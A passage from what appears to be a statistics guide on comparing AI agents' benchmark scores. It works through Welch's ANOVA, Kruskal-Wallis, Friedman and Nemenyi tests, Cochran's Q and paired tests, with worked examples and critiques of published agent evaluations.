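Textbooks often call Kruskal-Wallis a test of medians. This is correct if the agents' score distributions have the same shape and spread and differ only by a shift up or down. Shifting one agent's distribution up by four points raises its median and mean by four points and makes a random run by that agent more likely to outscore a random run by another, so evidence for one of these differences is evidence for all of them.

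If the score distributions differ in shape, the Kruskal-Wallis test can reject the null hypothesis even when the medians are equal. Suppose one agent's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 60. Another agent scores between 49 and 50 in half of its runs, and its other scores are spread evenly between 50 and 100. Both medians are 50, but the second agent scores higher in 71% of random pairings, so with enough runs the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis.

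One agent can have higher ranks on average while another has the higher mean score. Suppose one agent scores 60 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, and another always scores 55. The first agent wins 90% of pairings, but its mean is only 54. Agents that usually do well and occasionally fail completely are common enough for this to matter. If the total score matters most in practice, the higher-ranked agent can be the wrong choice even when H is significant.

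A large p-value doesn't show that agents are the same, though it is sometimes reported as if it did. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with exceptions and revised conclusions, generated test sets from 20 seeds, with 30 conversations per seed. It used a Kruskal-Wallis test to compare results across seeds for each of 16 combinations of model and configuration. The smallest p-value was 0.07, and the paper concludes that different seeds produce "statistically equivalent datasets". An estimate of how much accuracy varies between seeds, with a confidence interval, would be better evidence for equivalence because it would show how large a difference remains plausible.

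*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar inference about learning agents that must discover hidden rules. It compared colour-based rules with the corresponding shape-based rules, using 35 runs per rule, and 29 of 30 Kruskal-Wallis tests gave p-values above 0.05. This is some evidence against very large differences, but with 35 runs per rule and roughly normal scores, such a test detects a difference of half a standard deviation only about half the time.

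In another part of the study, the researchers used three measures to check whether repeated runs on the same rule gave similar results. They described the runs as "not different" on any measure with a non-significant result, and every rule had at least one such measure. This is a weak standard, because three measures give three chances to miss a difference.

### Unequal variances and Welch's ANOVA

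The F statistic divides by a single pooled variance, which is misleading if some agents' scores vary much more than others'. The problem is worst when the numbers of runs also differ. Suppose an expensive agent has 5 runs with a standard deviation of 10, and two cheap agents have 20 runs each with a standard deviation of 2. The cheap agents supply 38 of the 42 degrees of freedom, so the pooled variance is only 13.1. The F-test in effect uses a standard error of 1.6 points for the expensive agent's mean, when it is really 4.5, so a lucky or unlucky set of five runs can easily look like a real difference.

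If the erratic agent has the most runs instead, the pooled variance is too large for the other agents, and the test misses real differences. Giving every agent the same number of runs helps but doesn't remove the problem. If three agents have standard deviations of 1, 5 and 10, the F-test has a false positive rate of about 7%, however large that number is.

Switching to ranks does not reliably solve the problem of unequal spread. The Kruskal-Wallis null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, so a significant result may reflect a difference in spread rather than one agent being better. Kruskal and Wallis worked through an extreme case with two samples of eight from populations with the same mean. One population was so variable that its values always fell outside the range of the other sample, on average half above and half below. A test at the 1% level rejected the null hypothesis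 about 7% of the time.

Kruskal and Wallis found this reassuring, given how extreme the case was, and conjectured that the test might be fairly insensitive to unequal spread. Their conjecture seems too optimistic for other sample sizes. In the same extreme case with two large samples of equal size, a test at the 5% level rejects about 11% of the time. If the agent with the more variable scores has far fewer runs than the other, the rate approaches 26%.

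Welch's ANOVA keeps the comparison of means but drops the pooled variance. It gives each agent a weight *w*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ², so an agent whose mean is known precisely counts for more. The weights add up to *w*, and *x̃* is the weighted average of the agents' means. The statistic is

W = [Σ *w*ᵢ(*x̄*ᵢ − *x̃*)² / (*g* − 1)] ÷ [1 + 2(*g* − 2)*A* / (*g*² − 1)]

where *A* = Σ(1 − *w*ᵢ/*w*)²/(*n*ᵢ − 1). The researcher compares W with an F distribution that has *g* − 1 and (*g*² − 1)/(3*A*) degrees of freedom. The second number is usually not whole and is smaller than in ordinary ANOVA, to allow for the uncertainty in estimating each variance separately. For J, K and L, the result is W(2, 7.98) = 10.33, with p = 0.006. That is weaker than the 0.0015 from ordinary ANOVA, because these three agents have similar variances and pooling them would have been harmless.

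In *Taking Parametric Assumptions Seriously*, Delacre and colleagues (2019) argue for using Welch's version by default. They simulated 3,840 combinations of group sizes, variances and distributions, with a million data sets for each. When variances were equal and scores were normal, Welch's test had only slightly less power than the F-test. When variances were unequal, its false positive rate was generally much closer to 5%. Researchers rarely check whether variances are equal. Of 116 articles from a leading psychology journal, 14% reported a one-way F-test, but only one article showed any sign of accounting for unequal variances.

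With only a handful of runs, choosing Welch's ANOVA in advance is better than the common practice of using it only if a preliminary test rejects equal variances. That test can miss large differences in variance. When two agents have the same true variance and five runs each, one sample variance is more than 9.6 times the other in 5% of experiments, so a test at the 0.05 level does not reject equal variances when the ratio is smaller than that.

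The argument for Welch's test is strong when there are plenty of runs. Agents often differ in reliability as well as average score, so there is seldom a good reason to assume equal variances. The argument is weaker with five or ten runs per agent. Delacre and colleagues found that Welch's test doesn't keep false positives near 5% when scores are skewed and there are fewer than 50 observations per group, at least with up to four groups. An algorithm that fails completely in a few runs produces this kind of skew. Welch's test also loses power when the agent with the highest mean is the most variable, because it gives that agent less weight. If an agent scores the same in every run, its variance is zero and W cannot be calculated.

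Welch's ANOVA is still a better default than the F-test for comparing means, but a p-value of 0.04 from five skewed scores per agent is weak evidence with either test. Running every agent the same number of times makes both tests more reliable.

### Finding out which agents differ

A significant omnibus test shows that at least one agent differs from the others, but not which one. Post-hoc tests compare particular pairs of agents, and the right post-hoc test depends on which omnibus test was used.

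After ordinary ANOVA, Tukey's test compares each pair of agents. It divides the difference between their means by √(pooled variance/*n*) and compares the result, called *q*, with a critical value that the largest *q* among all the pairs would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. This keeps the probability of any false positive at 5%, so no further correction is necessary. With three agents and 12 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 3.77, so the means of two agents in the example must differ by at least 6.1 points for the difference to be significant.

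The Games-Howell test compares pairs of agents after Welch's ANOVA, using only the variances of the two agents in each pair.

Dunn's test goes with Kruskal-Wallis. Dunn (1964), in *Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums*, proposed keeping the ranks from the pooled data as a convenient alternative to ranking each pair separately. Without ties, the statistic is

*z* = difference in mean rank ÷ √[*N*(*N* + 1)/12 × (1/*n*ᵢ + 1/*n*ⱼ)]

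*Dunn's Test of Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums* (Dinno) states the null hypothesis for each pair as a probability of one half that a random score from one agent is larger than a random score from the other. Dunn's *z* needs a separate correction for the number of comparisons. The table uses the Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, which divides the significance level by three. Holm's method is generally a better choice.

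| Pair | Difference in means | Tukey *q* (critical value 3.77) | Games-Howell *q* (critical value about 4.05) | Dunn *z* (critical value 2.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K − J | 4 | 2.46 | 2.48 | 1.20 |
| L − K | 7 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 1.84 |
| L − J | 11 | 6.78 | 6.57 | 3.04 |

L is significantly better than J in all three tests, and K and J do not differ significantly in any of them. The results for L and K vary between tests, partly because Dunn's formula uses the variance of all 15 ranks, which is 20. That variance includes the large gap between L and J, whereas the variance of the ranks within each agent averages only 7.7. The Conover-Iman test, a less common follow-up to Kruskal-Wallis, uses the smaller figure, and with it the difference between L and K is significant (p of about 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction).

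Pooled ranks also make the comparison of L and K depend on J's scores. Dunn's test gives *z* = 1.84 for L and K (p = 0.066 before correction), but an exact Mann-Whitney test on their ten runs alone gives p = 0.032.

The choice between Tukey and Games-Howell matters more when variances differ. Juarros-Basterretxea, Aonso-Diego and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Tests in One-Way ANOVA*, simulated three groups with equal means, equal sizes and standard deviations of 1, 5 and 10. Tukey's test found at least one false difference in 8 to 11% of the simulations, and Games-Howell did in 5 to 7%. Tukey's rate was still 8% with 1,000 observations per group, so collecting more data does not solve the problem. The simulated rates may be slightly too high, since Tukey's test gave 5.3 to 5.9% with equal variances and equal group sizes, where the theoretical rate is exactly 5%, but this excess is too small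 to explain the advantage of Games-Howell under unequal variances.

### What happens when the scores are matched

In the running example, agents A, B and C attempt the same ten environments. One-way ANOVA treats their 30 scores as unrelated and gives F(2,27) = 0.11, p ≈ 0.90. The Kruskal-Wallis test gives H = 0.11, p ≈ 0.95. Both results suggest that the agents are practically indistinguishable, although the paired analysis of A and B gave p ≈ 0.0008.

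The numerator of F is 75 and the denominator is 703. The denominator is so large because one-way ANOVA counts differences in difficulty between environments as noise, and these differences account for about 95% of the variation in the table. B would have to lead both other agents by about 27 points for the result to be significant.

Ranking the scores doesn't help, because the ranks also reflect the difficulty of the environments. The three rank sums are 148.5, 161.5 and 155, and each would be 155 if there were no difference between the agents. Kruskal and Wallis excluded this use in their original paper, writing that "if the data are matched H is not appropriate", and recommended Friedman's test instead.

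An F far below 1 is a warning sign that the scores may not be independent. When scores are independent and the agents are equally good, F averages about 1. When the agents share environments, their means rise and fall together, so the numerator of F is small while the denominator stays large.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used one-way ANOVA to compare six language models on matched scores. Each model attempted the same 19 tasks ten times, using tools such as a calendar and an email search. One score measured whether repeated runs used the same tools in the same order, and another measured whether they gave those tools the same inputs. The models differed significantly in how consistently they chose and ordered tools (F = 3.52, p = 0.003), but not in how consistently they chose inputs (F = 1.61, p = 0.15).

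Yagubyan acknowledges that a mixed model would suit the shared tasks better and calls the simple ANOVA "conservative but adequate". This is a reasonable defence of the significant result, because ignoring the matching makes a false positive less likely if tasks that are hard for one model are also hard for the others. The difference in tool choice is therefore probably real.

The defence doesn't apply to the non-significant result, because a conservative test is likely to miss real differences. Average consistency of inputs ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Yagubyan attributes the lack of significance to variation between tasks, which an analysis of matched scores would have removed.

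The paper also concludes that clearer task instructions improve consistency more than changing the model does. It bases this partly on comparing a standardized difference of 0.74 between ambiguous and clear tasks with an eta squared of 0.08 for the choice of model. These effect sizes are on different scales. Since four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous, a standardized difference of 0.74 corresponds to an eta squared of about 0.08, the same as for the choice of model.

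## Comparing several agents on the same environments: repeated-measures ANOVA and the Friedman test

One-way ANOVA did not detect a difference between agents A, B and C because it treated differences in difficulty between environments as noise. Repeated-measures ANOVA removes those differences by subtracting each environment's average score, and the Friedman test removes them by ranking the agents within each environment. The two tests reach opposite conclusions in the running example.

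### Taking difficulty out of the error term

Repeated-measures ANOVA splits the variation in the table of scores into three sums of squares. With *n* environments, *k* agents and *x*ᵢⱼ for the score of agent *j* in environment *i*, they are

agents: *n* Σ(*x̄*ⱼ − *x̄*)²

environments: *k* Σ(*x̄*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

error: Σ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ᵢ − *x̄*ⱼ + *x̄*)²

where *x̄*ⱼ is an agent's mean, *x̄*ᵢ is an environment's mean and *x̄* is the mean of all the scores. The error is whatever the agent's overall level and the environment's difficulty cannot explain. In environment 8, for example, the three agents average 65.3, and C's overall mean is 0.8 below the mean of all scores. C should therefore score about 64.6 there. It scores 43, which leaves an error of −21.6.

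| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 149 | 2 | 74.6 |
| Environments | 18,132 | 9 | 2,014.7 |
| Error | 862 | 18 | 47.9 |

F is the mean square for agents divided by the mean square for error, which gives F(2,18) = 1.56, with p about 0.24. The denominator is 48, down from 703 in one-way ANOVA, but the result is still not significant.

This is surprising because the paired t-test on A and B alone gave *t* = 4.93 and p ≈ 0.0008. With two agents, repeated-measures ANOVA is equivalent to the paired t-test (F = *t*²), so it would have given F = 24.3. Adding C hides the difference between A and B.

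This is because the mean square for error is always half the variance of the paired differences, averaged over all pairs of agents.

| Pair | Mean difference | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| C − A | 1.5 | 129.2 |
| C − B | −3.8 | 146.6 |

The three variances average 95.8, and half of that is 47.9. The two large variances come from C's collapse in environment 8, which alone produces 81% of the error sum of squares. The collapse also lowers C's mean, but it adds far more to the error than to the differences between the agents.

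### Sphericity

Repeated-measures ANOVA applies one error term to every comparison. That is justified if the paired differences have the same variance for every pair of agents, an assumption called sphericity. In the example, the variances range from 11.6 to 146.6, so the assumption looks badly wrong.

Violations of sphericity produce too many false positives, as the simulation study *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* confirms for normal data. The false positive rate is highest when one agent's scores are erratic and all the others' rise and fall together. In that case, a test at the 5% level with three agents, ten environments and normal scores has a false positive rate of about 9%. With ten agents, the rate is about 19%.

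The usual remedy is the Greenhouse-Geisser correction. It multiplies both degrees of freedom by an estimate of ε, which is 1 when sphericity holds and 1/(*k* − 1) in the worst case. For A, B and C, ε is 0.56, close to the minimum of 0.5. The degrees of freedom fall from 2 and 18 to 1.12 and 10.1, and p stays at about 0.24. The correction protects against false positives, but it leaves F unchanged, so it cannot help detect the difference between A and B.

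### Ranking agents within each environment

Milton Friedman published his test in 1937 to avoid the assumption of normality. The test ranks the agents separately in each environment, with 1 for the best. Tied agents share an average rank, as in the Kruskal-Wallis test.

| Environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rank sum | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
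| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 2.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 1.7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 1.5 |

Under the null hypothesis, all six orderings of the three agents are equally likely in every environment, so each rank sum should be close to 20. With *R*ⱼ for the rank sum of agent *j*, the test statistic is

χ² = 12 / [*nk*(*k* + 1)] × Σ*R*ⱼ² − 3*n*(*k* + 1)

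Here the Friedman statistic is (12/120) × (28² + 17² + 15²) − 120 = 129.8 − 120 = 9.8. A chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.007.

That distribution is an approximation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the rule of thumb that it needs more than ten environments and more than five agents. Smaller experiments call for exact tables, which also put 9.8 below the 1% level. For larger ones Demšar recommends a version by Iman and Davenport, who showed in 1980 that the chi-square version is too conservative:

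F = (*n* − 1)χ² / [*n*(*k* − 1) − χ²]

In the example, F = (9 × 9.8)/(20 − 9.8) = 8.65. An F distribution with *k* − 1 = 2 and (*k* − 1)(*n* − 1) = 18 degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.002.

The Iman-Davenport statistic is the F from a repeated-measures ANOVA on the ranks. Differences between agents account for 9.8 of the ranks' total sum of squares of 20, and error accounts for the other 10.2, so F is (9.8/2)/(10.2/18) = 8.65, as before. Differences between environments contribute nothing because the ranks in each environment add up to six. The agents' share of the variation, 9.8/20 or 49%, is an effect size called Kendall's W. It would be 100% if the agents finished in the same order in every environment.

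### Why the two answers differ

If C had scored 72 in environment 8 instead of 43, it would still have come third there, behind A's 73, so every rank and the Friedman result would have been the same. The F from repeated-measures ANOVA would have risen from 1.56 to 12.5, with p ≈ 0.0004. The tests therefore disagree almost entirely because of the size of C's failure in environment 8, which the Friedman test ignores.

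Repeated-measures ANOVA tests whether the agents' average scores differ across environments like these. Agent C's score collapsed by 30 points in one of the ten environments, which makes its average very uncertain because the data don't show whether such failures happen in 2% of environments or 20%. The Friedman test checks whether some agents tend to finish ahead of others in the same environment. Agent A finishes last in eight of the ten, which would be unlikely if all orderings were equally likely.

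The best agent also depends on the measure. B has the highest mean score, 58.6 against 54.8 for C, but C has the better mean rank. Means are the better guide if the total score matters, and ranks are better if a narrow defeat matters as much as a heavy one, as in a tournament scored by wins. As with pairing, the researcher should choose between them before running the experiment.

### The case against ANOVA, and a reply

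Demšar's paper is about classifiers, but the experimental design is the same as for agents. Each classifier runs on every data set, and the data set is the unit of analysis. Demšar argues that ANOVA is unsuitable for such comparisons mainly because nothing about learning algorithms or data sets guarantees sphericity, and because violating it affects the post-hoc tests even more than the omnibus test. He also objects that accuracies across data sets may not be normally distributed, but calls this a minor problem unless the distribution has, for instance, two clear peaks.

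He also objects that averages of any kind may mean little, because a gain of two points may be trivial on an easy data set and impressive on a hard one. This objection is stronger for games with different scoring systems. If one game awards tens of points and another thousands, the second will dominate both the agents' means and the error term. Ranking the agents within each game avoids this problem, because scores from different games are never compared. The problem is smaller in the running example, because every environment uses the same scale from 0 to 100.

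In *Non-normal data in repeated measures ANOVA* (2023), Blanca Mena, Arnau Gras and colleagues simulated data from 20 distributions, with three to eight measures per subject and samples of 10 to 300. Non-normality had essentially no effect on the F-test's false positive rate or power, and they conclude that the test is generally robust to it when sphericity holds.

Because of that condition, the reply answers only the objection that Demšar had already called minor, not the main one. With agents, both assumptions often fail together, because an agent that occasionally collapses produces skewed scores and more variable differences from every other agent. C's differences from A have a skewness of about −2.4. A more recent simulation study, *Guidance for data analysis in split-plot designs when parametric assumptions are violated*, classes a skewness of 2.31 as an extreme departure from normality.

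The evidence that the Friedman test works better than ANOVA in practice is weaker than the test's popularity suggests. Demšar repeatedly compared common classifiers on random selections of ten data sets and found that the Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis more often than ANOVA when the classifiers were similar. He took this as a sign that real data violate ANOVA's assumptions, but acknowledged that nobody knows which rejections were correct. Friedman's own 1940 comparison of the two methods covered 56 problems. At the 5% level, the methods agreed on 50 problems, only ANOVA was significant on two, and only the Friedman test was significant on four.

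Using ranks also reduces power when ANOVA's assumptions hold. In large experiments with normal errors, the Friedman test needs about 40% more environments than ANOVA to detect a given difference among three agents. With ten agents, it needs about 15% more, because ten ranks preserve more of the information in the scores than three do.

The Friedman test is a reasonable default when the environments use different scales or when occasional failures shouldn't decide the result. Repeated-measures ANOVA with the Greenhouse-Geisser correction is better when all environments share a scale and the goal is to compare average scores.

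### The Nemenyi critical difference

After a significant Friedman test, researchers often use the Nemenyi test to find out which agents differ. Two agents differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = *q* √[*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*n*)]

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two agents' mean ranks when all orderings are equally likely. The multiplier *q* adjusts for the number of pairs compared. At the 5% level, *q* is 1.960 for two agents, 2.343 for three and 3.164 for ten in Demšar's table.

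For A, B and C, the critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/60), or 1.05. A's mean rank is 1.1 worse than B's and 1.3 worse than C's, so A differs significantly from both. B and C are only 0.2 apart, so they do not differ significantly. The result for A and B is fragile. If they had swapped ranks in one environment where B beat A, the gap would have been 0.9 or less, which is below the critical difference.

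A Friedman test can be significant even when pairwise comparisons find no significant differences. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets and obtained a Friedman statistic of 9.28 and an Iman-Davenport F of 3.69, above the critical value of 2.85. The best and worst mean ranks were 1.18 apart, less than the critical difference of 1.25. He could conclude only that some of the versions differed at the 5% level.

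The Nemenyi test is conservative. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, compared all ten pairs of five classifiers on 30 data sets. The Nemenyi test found four significant differences. Holm's correction, applied to the same ranks, found five, and the most powerful method they tried found eight.

### When other agents decide the verdict

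A more fundamental objection is that a comparison of two agents by their mean ranks depends on which other agents are in the experiment. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that this dependence can create or hide differences between the two.

In the first example from Benavoli and colleagues, one algorithm scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on ten others, and a second does the reverse. A test of these two alone gives p = 1. The example then adds three more algorithms. On the first ten data sets, all three land between the original two, so the first algorithm ranks last, four places below the second. On the other ten, none of the added algorithms falls between the original two, so they are only one rank apart. The mean ranks of the original pair now differ by 1.5, more than the 1.4 needed for significance, although their scores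 have not changed.

Something similar can happen by accident when a researcher submits a new agent along with several weaker variants of it. Where the new agent beats a rival, the variants may rank between the two and widen the new agent's lead. Where the rival wins, the variants rank below both and don't widen the rival's lead. The variants therefore exaggerate the new agent's advantage.

The opposite problem occurs when the added agents are much better than the pair of interest. In a second example from Benavoli and colleagues, one algorithm beats another by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and three far stronger algorithms take the top three places on all 20 data sets. The original two can only finish fourth or fifth, but the formula allows for any place from first to fifth, which makes the variance of their difference in mean rank five times too large. The mean-rank test detects that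 one is better in 4.6% of experiments, while a sign test on the two algorithms alone detects it in 94%.

This can happen in the running example. Suppose two new agents, D and E, beat A, B and C in every environment. The ranks of A, B and C all rise by two, so the gaps between them stay at 1.1, 1.3 and 0.2, but the critical difference increases from 1.05 to 1.93. Neither B nor C now differs significantly from A, although the results for these three agents relative to one another have not changed.

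Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair separately, usually with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and correcting for the number of comparisons. When they compared two real classifiers on 54 data sets, the signed-rank test gave p = 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers were in the experiment. The mean-rank test gave a significant difference between the two in seven of the ten possible groups that combined them with two others.

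In the running example, signed-rank tests give p = 0.004 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and about 0.7 for B and C. After Holm's correction, only A and B differ significantly. The Nemenyi test also found a significant difference between A and C, but the signed-rank test, unlike the Nemenyi test, partly accounts for how badly C failed in environment 8.

The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed, which is doubtful with nine modest gains and one large loss. Benavoli and colleagues suggest the sign test for such cases, but it has less power. It gives p = 0.021 for both A versus B and A versus C, and neither result is significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons. Pairwise tests are still preferable to the Nemenyi test, because a claim about two agents should depend only on those two agents' scores.

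ANOVA has a related weakness, because its pooled error term includes every agent's scores. Tukey's test after the repeated-measures ANOVA would require a difference of 7.9 points between any two agents. B leads A by 5.3 points, which would be enough if C were left out of the analysis.

### Ten agents in a virtual laboratory

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests on language-model agents that operate simulated laboratory instruments. The instruments replay data from real physics experiments, and a typical task is to sweep a voltage and a magnetic field, then extract a physical quantity from the measurements. Ten agent configurations attempted each of 37 tasks five times, giving 1,850 runs. A language model graded every run from 0 to 4.

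The team first averaged the five trials to get one score per agent and task. The Friedman statistic was 88.1 with 9 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻¹⁴), so the ten agents are not equivalent. However, Kendall's W is only about 0.26, so the agents' ranking varied considerably from task to task.

With ten agents and 37 tasks, the critical difference was 2.23 ranks. Of the 45 pairs, 17 differed by more than this, mostly pairs of one strong and one weak agent. Mean scores ranged from 1.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2.22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Most neighbours in the ranking were not significantly different, and Cai and colleagues sensibly treat the order as context rather than as a main finding. The Nemenyi test's weaknesses are another reason for caution, and some of the other 28 pairs might well differ in direct tests.

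Cai and colleagues did use direct tests for comparisons of particular interest. In two pairs of agents, both agents used the same model and differed only in their reasoning-effort setting. The gains from more effort were small, at 0.09 points (p = 0.112) and 0.12 points (p = 0.062), and neither was significant in signed-rank tests on the 37 task averages. They describe these as null results with limited power.

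None of these tests accounts for grader errors. When a second language model regraded 207 of the runs, it gave the same score to 79% of them and was more lenient by 0.16 points on average. Uniform leniency would hardly affect the ranks, but a bias towards one agent's style of answer would. The agents ranked third to seventh had average scores within 0.13 points of each other, so even a slight bias of this kind could reorder them.

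### Pass-or-fail scores

If each agent attempts each task once and either passes or fails, ranking produces mostly ties. Cochran's Q is the version of the Friedman test for this case. Let *G*ⱼ be the number of tasks that agent *j* passes and *L*ᵢ the number of agents that pass task *i*. Then

Q = (*k* − 1)[*k* Σ*G*ⱼ² − (Σ*G*ⱼ)²] / [*k* Σ*L*ᵢ − Σ*L*ᵢ²]

If the agents are equally good and there are enough tasks, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't affect Q, because it provides no evidence about which agent is better.

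Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, applied the test to three systems that let a language model fix software through typed commands: mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, each system attempted the 80 tasks of the Claw-SWE-Bench Lite benchmark once, and they solved 47, 61 and 55 tasks respectively. The results imply that the systems' outcomes differed on 28 tasks, which makes the denominator 56. Q is therefore 2 × [3 × (47² + 61² + 55²) − 163²]/56 = 10.57, and p = 0.005.

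The team repeated the comparison with a second model and on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Q ranged from 10.57 to 16.00 across the four comparisons, so the choice of system mattered in all four.

To find out which systems differed, Bin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is a sign test on the tasks that only one of the two systems solved. On the 80 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-agent solved 17 that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved three that SWE-agent failed. The exact p-value is 0.0026, or 0.023 after Holm's correction for all 12 pairs in the study.

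The size of a lead is a poor guide to significance here. In the same comparison, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 10 percentage points, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15 before correction). OpenHands solved 16 tasks that mini-SWE-agent did not, and mini-SWE-agent solved 8 that OpenHands did not. On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent led OpenHands by only 7 points, but it solved 25 tasks that OpenHands did not, while OpenHands solved only 4 that SWE-agent did not, and the difference was significant (corrected p = 0.001).

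The order of the systems also depended on the benchmark. OpenHands solved more tasks than mini-SWE-agent on Claw-SWE-Bench Lite and fewer on SWE-bench Lite, although neither difference was significant after correction. A significant Q on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how the same systems would rank on another.

One attempt per task is enough for a valid test, but chance successes and failures make the test less sensitive. Repeating each task gives a more precise estimate of how often each agent solves it. Each agent's score on a task is then a proportion rather than a pass or a fail, so the Friedman test or repeated-measures ANOVA replaces Cochran's Q.

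## Comparing two agents on the same environments: the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test both use the difference between the two agents' results in each environment. The t-test uses the sizes of the differences, while the signed-rank test uses only their signs and the order of their sizes. In the running example, the tests agree about B but give quite different p-values for C. The ranks below order the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring signs.

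| Environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 3 | 5 | −1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Rank | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| C − A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | −30 | 9 | 8 |
| Rank | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

### The paired t-test

The paired t-test treats the differences as a single sample and compares their mean with zero. With *n* environments, a mean difference *d̄* and a standard deviation *s* of the differences,

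*t* = *d̄* / (*s*/√*n*)

If the differences are independent and normally distributed with a true mean of zero, *t* follows Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

*d̄* ± *t*\* × *s*/√*n*

where *t*\* is the two-sided critical value, 2.26 for 9 degrees of freedom.

The differences between B and A have a standard deviation of 3.40, which gives the standard error of 1.08 and the *t* of 4.93 reported earlier.

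For C against A, the mean difference is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 11.4. The standard error is 3.59, so t(9) = 0.42 and p ≈ 0.69, with an interval from −6.6 to 9.6. Environment 8 causes nearly all of this uncertainty. The other nine differences average 5 points with a standard deviation of 2.7, and on their own they would give p ≈ 0.0006.

An unusually good result can also weaken a t-test, because it increases the standard error along with the mean. If B had scored 100 in environment 1 instead of 15, its average lead would rise from 5.3 to 13.8 points, but *t* would fall to 1.66, with p about 0.13. As a single difference grows without limit, *t* approaches 1 or −1 whatever the other differences are, so one enormous win can never make the result significant by itself.

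### The signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon, a chemist at the American Cyanamid Company, wanted a quicker alternative to the many t-statistics he was calculating from laboratory data. In 1945 he published the signed-rank test, along with the rank-sum test for unpaired data, in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (reprinted 1992). The signed-rank test has four steps.

1. Subtract one agent's score from the other's in each environment.
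2. Rank the differences by absolute size, giving the smallest a rank of 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and, separately, those of the negative differences (W−). The two sums always total *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten environments.
4. Calculate how often the smaller sum would be this small if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

B loses to A only in environment 3, where the difference has rank 1, so the rank sums are W+ = 54 and W− = 1. The ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. W− is 1 or less in only two of them, one with no losses for B and one where B's only loss has rank 1. Two more patterns favour A just as strongly, so the exact two-sided p-value is 4/1,024, or about 0.004.

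C also loses only once, but that loss has rank 10, so the sums are 45 and 10. The p-value depends on how many sets of different ranks add up to 10 or less. There is one set for a total of 0 (no losses), one each for 1 and 2, two for 3 (rank 3 alone, or ranks 1 and 2), and so on up to ten sets for a total of 10. That makes 43 sets out of a possible 1,024. Doubling the count for a two-sided test gives p = 86/1,024, or about 0.084.

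Larger experiments often use a normal approximation. With *T* for the smaller rank sum,

*z* = [*T* − *n*(*n* + 1)/4] / √[*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24]

This gives 0.007 for B and 0.074 for C, which is close enough for most purposes but unnecessary with ten environments.

With very few environments, the normal approximation to the Wilcoxon test can produce a false claim of significance. Five environments allow only 32 sign patterns, so even if one agent wins all five, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the exact test can never be significant at the 5% level. The normal approximation gives 0.043 for the same result. Six environments allow 64 patterns, and six wins give an exact p-value of 0.031. The paired t-test has no such minimum. It can give a tiny p-value with three environments if the differences are nearly equal, but that p-value depends heavily on the assumption of normality.

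### How much a collapse should count

| | B − A | C − A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (95% interval) | 5.3 (2.9 to 7.7) | 1.5 (−6.6 to 9.6) |
| Paired t-test | t(9) = 4.93, p ≈ 0.0008 | t(9) = 0.42, p ≈ 0.69 |
| W+ and W− | 54 and 1 | 45 and 10 |
| Signed-rank test | p ≈ 0.004 | p ≈ 0.084 |
| Rank-based estimate (95% interval) | 5.5 (3 to 8) | 4.5 (−11 to 7) |

If C had lost environment 8 by 10 points instead of 30, the t-test's p-value would have dropped from 0.69 to 0.07. The signed-rank p-value would have stayed at 0.084, because that loss would still have been the largest difference. It would also have stayed the same if C had scored zero there.

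The signed-rank test partly accounts for the collapse. If C had lost by half a point, the loss would have had rank 1 and p would have been 0.004. However, the test does not account for how much larger the loss was than the other differences.

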